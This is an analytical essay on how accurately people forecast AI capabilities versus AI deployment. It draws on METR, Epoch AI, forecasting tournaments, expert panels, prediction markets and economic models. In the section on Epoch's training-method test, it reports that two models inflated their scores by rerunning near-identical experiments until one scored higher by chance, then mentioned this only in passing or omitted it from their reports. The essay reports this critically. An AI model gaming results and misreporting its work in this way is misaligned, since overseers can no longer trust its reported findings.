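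The best outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The 11-week investigation included internal data on unreleased models and interviews with roughly 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to roughly 1.8 times the old rate, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August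 that its research was not yet moving twice as fast.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The index covers tasks with clear answers, so progress on vaguer work may be slower.

Some well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks events are now several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress.

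This is hard to forecast partly because faster staff don't produce equally faster progress. Researchers still have to wait for experiments, which depend on computing power. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. Its staff reported a fourfold gain, so they would need to become about 40 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that they would need to be only about 5 times as productive. Forecasters who agree on how much AI helps each employee could therefore still disagree widely about when the next model will be released.

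A model used inside a company can also pose risks before its public release. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Can the models invent a training method?

Leading a quarter of the tasks in AI research is different from coming up with the research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether a model could discover a training method as good as one in a recent human paper that the model had never seen. The human method trains a model using its own earlier mistakes. Epoch gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a strong existing method to beat, no internet access, and 3,000 hours each on specialised AI training chips. The models had to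 think of an idea, program it, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. That fell to 15% after adjusting for much slower training and for changes the rules didn't allow. The improvement also seems to have come from techniques Sol had already learned. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models inflated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, an effect they had predicted in their recorded reasoning. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that used such results would need people to check them, which would reduce the time saved. This behavior is also a reason for some caution about the 26% figure, since Claude supplied those ratings.

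Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed to match the human paper's result even though they had probably seen the paper during training. So having the idea isn't the only difficulty. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different weakness. They gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

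Models do much better with a fixed target. Prime Intellect, an AI company, asked them to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The starting method took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the gap between them. None of the models tested invented a fundamentally new method, but a company can make a lot of progress by improving known ones, so weak results on invention don't rule out the acceleration that METR measured.

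Epoch's test also covers only one invention, and a published paper is a demanding standard because most research ideas fail. A typical human team with the same 3,000 hours might not have matched the paper either, so the 15% doesn't mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher.

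## Forecasters scored on capability and on deployment

In many of the cases so far, some people forecast what AI could do and others forecast who would use it, so differences in accuracy may come from the forecasters rather than the subject. In a few exercises, the same people forecast both over the same period.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI a year later. According to an analysis by Epoch AI, 421 people answered, most of whom had heard about the survey through the site's newsletter or its posts on X. The respondents were not typical, as half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

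The table gives their median forecasts. The last column is the actual change divided by the predicted change, so 100% is a perfect forecast and 200% means the measure moved twice as far as they expected.

| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual change ÷ predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
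| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

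On RE-Bench, the code a model starts from scores 0 and a strong human solution scores 1, so a model that beats that solution scores above 1. Revenue here means December's revenue multiplied by 12.

Epoch AI concluded that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks and had mixed results on real-world effects. That is a fair reading of the forecasts and outcomes, but the benchmark forecasts look worse in the last column, where only two of the five were close. SWE-Bench scores rose by little more than half the predicted amount. A forecast of no change would have missed by 9.2 points, not much worse than the median forecaster's 7.1. Cybench scores rose 1.7 times as much as predicted.

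The FrontierMath forecast was also easier than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. Of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard, 275 answered after that announcement, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. When they answered, 22 of the 38.7 percentage points between the old score and the final one were already public.

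Among forecasters who explained their answers in writing, those who guessed too low on Cybench tended not to extend the existing trend. Many also thought AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test, so part of their error was about disclosure rather than capability. On SWE-Bench, forecasters reasoned that companies were training hard for the test and that scores usually climb quickly through the middle of the range. Epoch AI finds those arguments sound and is puzzled that scores didn't get closer to 90%.

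### The outdated revenue figure

The revenue forecast looks like the survey's worst miss, apart from public concern, but the survey gave people a starting figure that was too low. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure forecasters were shown. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of $21.8 billion. Actual revenue grew by a factor of 4.75, so the dollar increase was 156% of the predicted increase, a smaller error than on Cybench. Epoch AI, however, judges from the written answers that many people expected revenue to double or triple, which gives a forecast of at most $19.2 billion and an error slightly larger than on Cybench.

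Either way, the revenue forecast is no longer an outlier, although it is still worse than most of the benchmark forecasts. The bad starting figure also points to a disadvantage for people who forecast deployment. Anyone can look up a benchmark score on the day a company announces it, but a private company's revenue often becomes public months late, if at all.

The survey's other questions don't neatly separate capability from deployment. Public concern about technology rose by about a ninth of the predicted amount, but that question is about politics, and Epoch AI suspects that many people just picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

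Three usable questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk level it assigned to its models in a given area. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1. The three forecasts score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. These forecasts were about capability, though the outcomes also depended on OpenAI's judgement. Three forecasts are too few to show much about anyone's skill.

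That leaves revenue as the survey's only measure of deployment. One forecast over one year can't establish that deployment is harder to predict.

Ajeya Cotra, who finished third in the survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and far too low for revenue, which she expected to reach about $17 billion. She points out that people are usually thought to make the opposite errors, underestimating benchmark scores and overestimating how useful AI will be.

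Her forecasts for the end of 2026 give some support to the claim that deployment is harder to predict. Her 20th and 80th percentiles for the three companies' revenue were $60 billion and $300 billion, a factor of 5 apart. For the length of the software tasks that a model can complete half the time, they were 15 hours and about 40 hours, a factor of 2.7 apart. Neither quantity has an upper limit. She was less sure about revenue even though she expected it to grow less than task length, by less than fourfold compared with about fivefold.

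### AI 2027 and its first year

In *AI 2027*, the scenario of rapid progress mentioned earlier, the same people made predictions about both capability and deployment. They graded the scenario's first year themselves in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimated that progress on the quantities they had predicted was about 65% as fast as in the scenario.

Revenue was one of the few things ahead of schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with $18 billion in the scenario. In the scenario, SWE-Bench scores rose from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, only about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario, but valuations depend as much on investors' expectations as on present use.

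The score for coding task length depends on which forecast you use. Progress was 4% faster than in a typical run of the model behind the scenario, but a third slower than the curve on the forecasters' published graph, which contained an error. AI's effect on the speed of AI research was also behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the beginning of 2025. So a bad starting estimate can make a forecast about AI research inaccurate too, when the quantity is this hard to measure.

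The 65% depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. The forecasters averaged over categories because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate the result.

*AI 2027* also made a correct qualitative prediction about deployment. It said that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that could, for example, order a burrito, but that these agents would struggle to find many users. OpenAI released such an agent that July, and it did struggle to find users.

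### The 2022 tournament

Capability forecasters did much worse over a longer period. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 people forecast AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Some were experts in one of these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of an earlier forecasting tournament about world events.

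The figures below are the probabilities that each group gave to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025).

| What happened | Experts on AI | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
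| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These were all forecasts of capability, and all of them were too pessimistic. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament ended, so the participants had less evidence than the people who answered AI Digest's questions two years later. That is a good explanation for the errors, but any forecast of capability several years ahead risks missing a similar development.

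The tournament's deployment questions were about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and climate experts expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Superforecasters therefore badly overestimated progress in green technology, while they badly underestimated progress in AI capabilities. These results don't show whether AI's capabilities or its deployment is harder to forecast, because carbon capture has few buyers, whereas chatbots have hundreds of millions of users.

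Across all 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule can't have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose faster than nearly everyone expected.

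### What forecasters disagree about

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but researchers can find out why forecasters disagree about that year. If forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become, better capability forecasts would bring them closer together. If they would still disagree after agreeing on capability, they differ about what happens once the capability exists.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used conditional forecasts to separate these two sources of disagreement. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Answering took about eight hours on average. Respondents made forecasts for the American economy overall, and then again on the assumption that one of three scenarios described AI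 in 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

Respondents read in the instructions that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or integration problems might delay its use. They also gave a probability for each scenario. The economists' answers are below, with medians in the last two columns.

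| Scenario | Average probability | Yearly GDP growth, 2030 | Work hours assisted by AI, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 38.6% | 2.0% | 8.0% |
| Moderate | 47.4% | 2.6% | 12.9% |
| Rapid | 14.0% | 3.3% | 24.2% |
| No scenario assumed | | 2.5% | 10.1% |

The economists thought it more likely than not that AI would reach at least the moderate scenario, but their overall growth forecast was barely above the recent rate of 2.4%. The reason they gave most often was that powerful technologies spread slowly and unevenly. Many cited electrification and personal computers as examples.

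Karger and colleagues split the variance of the forecasts into parts to measure the sources of disagreement. They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, A and B, who predict GDP growth. They combine the slow and moderate scenarios.

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Expected growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
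| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

If we pick A or B at random, then a scenario according to that person's probabilities, and then a growth rate from that person's forecast for the scenario, the rapid scenario comes up 25% of the time. A gives it four times the probability that B does, so A supplies 80% of the rapid cases, and average growth in them is 0.8 × 8.0 + 0.2 × 6.0 = 7.6%. The same calculation for the other scenario gives 2.24%, and the average across both scenarios is 3.58%.

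The variance between scenarios measures how far these averages lie from 3.58%:

0.25 × (7.6 − 3.58)² + 0.75 × (2.24 − 3.58)² = 5.39

The variance within scenarios has two parts. Each forecaster would be unsure of growth even if the scenario were known, which adds 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47. A and B also expect different growth in the same scenario, which adds 0.19. The total variance is 6.05, and 89% of it lies between scenarios.

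Most of that 89% comes from A's and B's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen, rather than from disagreement between them. If both accepted growth rates of 7.6% and 2.24% for the two scenarios but kept their own probabilities, A would expect growth of 4.38% and B 2.78%. The variance of those two numbers, 0.65, measures how much they disagree about how capable AI will be. They disagree less about what AI would do to growth (0.19).

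The experts in the survey were very different from A and B. The last column below covers economists and AI experts together.

| Source of variance | A and B | All experts, GDP growth in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 3% | 26.3% |
| Each person's uncertainty about the scenario | 78% | 4.2% |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 8% | 69.1% |

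Before rounding, the two rows about which scenario will happen add up to 4.6% of the experts' variance. Telling every expert which scenario would come true would therefore reduce the standard deviation of their pooled forecast only from 2.24 percentage points to about 2.19. By this measure, a perfect forecast of AI's capability in 2030 would barely improve a forecast of economic growth in 2050.

### Objections to this result

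How much forecasters disagree doesn't show how wrong they are. In 2022 superforecasters gave the Olympiad result an average chance of 2.3%, and a forecaster who relied on a consensus like that would have been wrong about capability. The experts in the 2026 survey could likewise agree about AI's progress and all be wrong.

GDP also depends on many things besides AI adoption. Some of the economists mentioned ageing, trade wars, climate change and falling immigration in explaining their forecasts. Two economists who agree about AI and its adoption could still disagree about immigration, and the method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement within a scenario. The 26.3% is therefore an upper limit on disagreement about AI's effects within a scenario, and the part that concerns adoption could be much smaller.

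Another problem is that the scenarios describe AI in 2030, so disagreement about how much AI improves between 2030 and 2050 counts as disagreement within a scenario, even though it is about capability. The forecasts for 2030 don't have this problem, and they give a similar result. Among economists, disagreement within scenarios accounts for 16.1% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030, and disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3%.

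Karger and colleagues acknowledge that each scenario combines mental work with robotics, so two people who both assume rapid progress may imagine different machines. They think this matters little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. Combining the slow and moderate scenarios also hides any disagreement about which of those two is more likely.

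The economist Tom Cunningham came to the opposite conclusion in 2025. Karger and colleagues quote his summary: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks people who expect enormous growth and people who expect very little mostly accept the same economic reasoning but imagine different AI systems. The productivity estimates compared earlier partly support him, since Acemoglu's inputs differed most from Aghion and Bunel's in how many tasks AI could affect.

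One survey result counts against him, and it doesn't depend on splitting the variance. Even when both groups assumed rapid progress, the median AI expert expected growth of 5.3% in 2050 and the median economist expected 3.5%. Both groups had read the same description of AI in 2030, although they may have pictured different progress after that year.

Cunningham and Karger's team may both be right about the people they studied. Cunningham's comparison includes people in the AI industry who expect far more growth than the survey's respondents did, and Karger and colleagues concede that their sample may have missed the most extreme views. If almost nobody in a sample thinks AI could cause explosive growth, the choice of scenario can't account for much of the variance. The survey also showed respondents historical growth rates on the page where they entered their forecasts, which may have kept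 those forecasts close to past rates.

The share of work hours assisted by AI is a much better measure of deployment than GDP, and it depends more on capability. The economists' median forecast of that share for 2030 is three times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, whereas their forecast of GDP growth is only 1.65 times as high. Karger and colleagues split the variance for five economic outcomes but not for work hours. Differences between scenarios would probably have accounted for more of the variance for work hours than they did for GDP.

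Conditional forecasts are also useful to people who disagree with the forecasters about AI. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance, the moderate one 40% and the slow one 10% can combine the economists' figures into a forecast for 2030: 0.5 × 24.2 + 0.4 × 12.9 + 0.1 × 8.0, or about 18% of work hours. This is approximate, since medians don't average exactly. The same calculation with the economists' own probabilities gives 12.6%, while their direct forecast was 10.1%.

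### The expert panel's forecasts of work hours

LEAP, the panel whose work-hours forecast appeared earlier, has the best record for comparing capability and deployment because the same people repeatedly forecast both. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its method. Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has sent monthly surveys to 339 experts, including leading computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy researchers. The experts give a best guess and a range for most quantities, and explain their reasons. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. Over the first three surveys, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49%.

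The panel's capability forecasts have been far too low. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but AI had passed that level by September 2026. A later survey, which closed on 20 December 2025, asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the forecast for 2026 amounted to about two. The gap was only about three problems, but the median expert had expected AI to need until the end of 2030 to close it.

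The same thing nearly happened again in spring 2026. The panel forecast the longest software task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, AI had made 84% of the progress that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

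The panel's forecasts of work hours have been much more accurate. The panel forecast that AI would assist 4% of work hours in 2025, and the outcome was 5.7%. But here too the forecasters had a bad starting figure, the 2% given in the survey. A later version of the study behind that figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%.

The experts predicted a rise of 2 points, from 2% to 4%, and the actual rise was 1.6 points, from 4.1% to 5.7%. They underestimated the level but slightly overestimated the change. If they had known the true starting figure and still expected it to double, they would have predicted 8.2% and been further off, so some of their accuracy was luck. Someone who knew the true starting figure and assumed no change would have missed by 1.6 points, about the same as the experts' 1.7.

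The share rose from 4.1% in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* (2026). The table extends that rise to the end of 2027 and 2030 in two ways.

| Year | Panel's forecast | If the share gains the same number of points each year | If it grows by the same percentage each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8% | 8.2% | 9.1% |
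| 2030 | 18% | 12% | 19% |

The forecast for 2027 looks good on either assumption. For 2030, the two assumptions give results 7 points apart, and the panel's forecast of 18% is near the higher one. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues started from an estimate of 3.35% and predicted 10.1%, which is below both results. The panel's median expert gave a 75% chance that the share would be at least 9% by 2030, and on current trends it will pass that level in 2027 or 2028.

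On this evidence, the same forecasters have predicted a measure of deployment better than they predicted benchmarks. But this is only one measure, and their forecast for driverless taxis looks too high. The share of work hours may also have been easy to predict over a short period because it rises by little more than a percentage point a year.

The forecast for 2030 is a harder test because reaching 18% of work hours would require people who already use AI to use it for more of their work. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the past week, and AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours. If those workers put in average hours, AI was assisting about 16% of their time. At that rate, AI would assist only about 16% of all work hours even if every American worker used it each week.

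## When deployment is harder to predict, and which methods help

The same expert panel predicted AI's share of work hours well but apparently predicted the spread of driverless taxis badly, so forecasters' skill can't fully explain why some forecasts are more accurate than others. The table compares those forecasts with others from the earlier cases.

| Forecast | Mainly about | Time span | Error | Main cause |
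|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling for hybrid corn in the South | Deployment | About 10 years | Too low | Seed got better and cheaper |
| Separate motors on small factory machines | Deployment | "Soon" | Too early | Factories kept working equipment |
| AI replaces radiologists at reading scans | Both | 5 to 10 years | Too early | Narrow models, then payment rules |
| Companies' launch dates for driverless taxis | Both | 1 to 5 years | Too early | Cars not yet safe enough |
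| Driverless share of ride-hailing in 2030 | Deployment | 5 years | Probably too high | Growth slowed, for unclear reasons |
| American firms' use of AI | Deployment | 6 months | Too high, later close | Firms were slow to act on early plans |
| AI's share of work hours in 2025 | Deployment | Under a year | Slightly too low | Starting figure was too low |
| Fall in traditional web searches | Deployment | 2 years | Too high | Google added AI answers to its search page |
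| AI writes 90% of code | Deployment | 3 to 6 months | Too early | Most companies adopted more slowly than Anthropic |
| Revenue of three AI companies in 2025 | Deployment | 1 year | Too low | Fast sales and an outdated starting figure |
| AI scores on mathematics tests | Capability | 3 to 5 years | Too low | Progress sped up |

Some deployment forecasts were too early and others too late, so adding a few years to every date would not have fixed them. Capability forecasts also erred in both directions: people underestimated AI on mathematics tests and overestimated it on city streets, where a system has to handle whatever it encounters.

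These cases aren't a fair sample. Hinton's forecast is famous because it failed, and a dull forecast that came true would probably not be in the table. The table is therefore better evidence about what causes errors than about how often they happen.

### Six reasons to expect deployment to be harder

A good reason has to make the outcome uncertain and not just slow. It also has to affect deployment more than it affects capability.

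Deployment depends on the decisions of millions of people, which makes a new use, such as treating a chatbot as a companion, hard to predict. But when people decide independently, their differences largely cancel. If each of 10,000 firms independently has a 20% chance of adopting a tool, the share that adopts it has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. If instead one regulator has a 20% chance of requiring the tool everywhere and otherwise bans it, the standard deviation is 40 points. American firms' recent forecasts of national AI use were accurate partly because of this cancelling.

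Reorganisation better explains the delay in the factories. Engineers knew by 1901 how much separate motors could raise output, but productivity didn't surge until after 1919. This explanation doesn't fit driverless taxis, because a passenger only needs an app and the companies still missed their dates by years.

*The Deployment Wall* describes reorganisation inside companies as six gates, from choosing a model to earning a measurable return. If 60% of projects passed each gate, fewer than 5% would pass all six. This roughly matches a finding cited in the paper that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit. But the paper's pass rates are illustrative, and many other sets of rates would give 5%, so the match doesn't show where projects fail. Its author also works for an IT services company, which gives him a reason to stress deployment over models.

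Law makes deployment harder to predict when an official might suddenly change or enforce a rule. California, for example, suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after its accident. A stable rule can make deployment easier to predict. As long as Medicare pays only for scans that a doctor reads, it is fairly safe to predict that American hospitals will let AI read very few scans alone.

Cruise's accident also shows that a sudden event can disrupt a single company, but the driverless taxi industry kept growing after it. Research has sudden events too, such as OpenAI's announcement of o3, which raised the best score on FrontierMath more than tenfold in a day.

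Poor data hurt the forecasts of AI revenue and work hours, which both started from figures that were too low. Better data would not have corrected Griliches's ceilings for hybrid corn, because acreage figures could not show how much the seed would improve.

Finally, a forecast can change what people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives the example of Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Moore's law was about technology rather than its adoption, but chip companies planned around it, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Henry Wallace predicted the spread of hybrid corn and then sold and promoted it. In both examples the forecaster's influence made the forecast more accurate. Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists had no such effect, since the number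 of training positions rose. Acting on a warning could also prevent what it predicted, but none of these cases is a clear example.

Deployment seems hardest to predict when one regulator, insurer or company can change the outcome for everybody, or when nobody has yet used the technology in the way the forecast describes. Reorganisation causes long delays, but there are too few good examples to tell how much the delays vary.

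### The case that capability is harder

Once a product exists, its adoption can be steadier than research progress, where a problem can stay unsolved for a century and then be solved in a week. Most people who used AI at work last month will use it next month, and AI's share of American work hours has been rising by little more than a percentage point a year.

In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a $1 million prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance by 2040 at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They disagreed this widely about a capability question, whose answer didn't depend on anyone buying or approving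 a product.

Longer-range forecasts of capability have also been unstable. In a 2022 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected to wait 38 years for machines that outperform humans at every task. A year later, the expected wait was 24 years.

The same RAND publication gives some support to the other side, rating trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and forecasts of economic impact as a weak one. However, the ratings reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate past forecasts were. Computing power is also an input to capability, so someone could predict it perfectly and still be surprised by what the resulting models can do.

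Adoption is steady only over short periods, and only on some measures. The revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, even though their products were already on sale at the start of the year.

### Which method for which question

The time spans below are judgements drawn from the cases, not measured limits.

| Question | Method | Useful time span | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
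| How far will adoption go where growth is already slowing? | S-curve | A few years | The fitted ceiling is too low |
| How long did similar changes take? | Reference class | 5 to 30 years | Past cases are mostly successes, and may not be similar enough |
| Which occupations will use AI most? | Exposure scores | 1 to 3 years | Predicts too much use by clerical workers, and gives no dates |
| How many firms will use AI soon? | Stated plans | 6 to 12 months | Too optimistic about new technology |
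| How much will a new measure change? | Expert panel | 1 to 3 years | Experts share the same errors and starting figures |
| Will a particular event happen by a set date? | Prediction market | Up to a year | Few people trade on distant or vague questions |
| What would follow from a given level of capability? | Economic model | 10 years or more | The modeller may leave out how adoption happens |

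S-curves are the most tempting of these methods to misuse, because they fit past data so well. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) shows that a curve fitted to early data tends to place the turning point close to the date of the forecast. For example, a paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 infections would peak that October and total 14.12 million worldwide. By September 2021, at least ten times that many infections had occurred.

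More precise data would not always help. Sandberg and colleagues describe a curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling, then slows. Before the halfway point, even perfect measurements contain no information about the ceiling. Similarly, when early adopters differ from everyone else, we can learn little from their behaviour about later adopters.

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, warns that curve-fitting programs make the curve level off as early and as low as the procedure allows. It advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. A cautious forecaster could go further and treat a ceiling fitted to early data as a lower bound on the true ceiling.

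Choosing between specialists and skilled generalists for an expert panel may matter less than people assume. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters in its 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Nobody knows yet whether forecasters who did well over those three years will also do well over five to eight. The tournament's questions about 2030 should help answer that, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

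### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, such as $1, if an event happens. A price of 30 cents means traders as a group treat the event as about 30% likely. Markets work best for questions with a clear answer on a known date, such as whether a regulator will authorise a product by the end of next year. Many questions about deployment concern the more distant future or have less clear answers.

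Distant questions tie up traders' money. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 60% chance and can buy the contract for 50 cents. The expected gain of 20% is excellent if the answer comes in three months, but over five years it is only 3.7% a year, and the trader might do better in the stock market. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) explains that traders with better options stay away, which makes long-dated prices less accurate. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest prediction markets, now pay interest on open positions. The interest makes long-dated contracts more attractive, but some traders will still prefer shares.

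*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) also finds that when a question is far from resolving, prices on both platforms are too low for likely events and too high for unlikely ones. A forecaster who sees a long-dated contract at 85 cents should therefore suspect that the true chance is higher than 85%.

Vague wording is harder to correct for. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025) asks what percentage of leaders will call their company's deployment "mature" in 2029. Forecasters on Metaculus don't buy contracts, so tied-up money isn't the obstacle, but only three people had answered, with a combined estimate of 75.4%. Even from a correct answer, we would learn little about how much the companies used AI, because each leader decides what "mature" means.

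Thin markets are also easy to manipulate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that people with money in AI companies may want to move a price to influence what others expect of AI.

### GATE, an economic model with almost no adoption delay

Economists can also write down how people make decisions and calculate what would follow. Epoch AI did this in GATE, short for the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. *GATE* (2025), the paper that describes it, divides the model into three linked parts:

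- Investment in chips and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.
- More effective compute increases the share of work tasks that AI can do and the number of copies that can run at once.
- AI labour raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment in AI.

A short formula connects computing power to tasks. Let C be the effective compute behind the best model, T the amount needed to automate every task, and f₀ the share of tasks automated at the start. Nothing changes until C reaches T/10^Δ. From there until C reaches T, the share of tasks that AI can do is

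f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log(T/10^Δ)) / Δ

with logarithms to base 10. In the default settings published by Epoch AI, T is 10^36.5 operations and Δ works out at about 6. Once automation starts to rise, each tenfold increase in effective compute therefore automates about a sixth of the tasks that people were still doing.

In the model, an imaginary planner runs the whole world economy and tries to make people's consumption as valuable as possible over time. Once AI can do a task, the planner uses it wherever the benefits exceed the costs. Adoption is almost instant because the planner doesn't have to persuade managers or get approval from regulators. The main delays come from building things, since the cost of chips rises steeply when the planner expands production quickly.

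Users can switch on three obstacles. One makes investors unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do, another reduces investment in research because developers can't capture all of its benefits, and the third stops workers from moving out of automated tasks into other work. None of them makes a firm wait before using AI.

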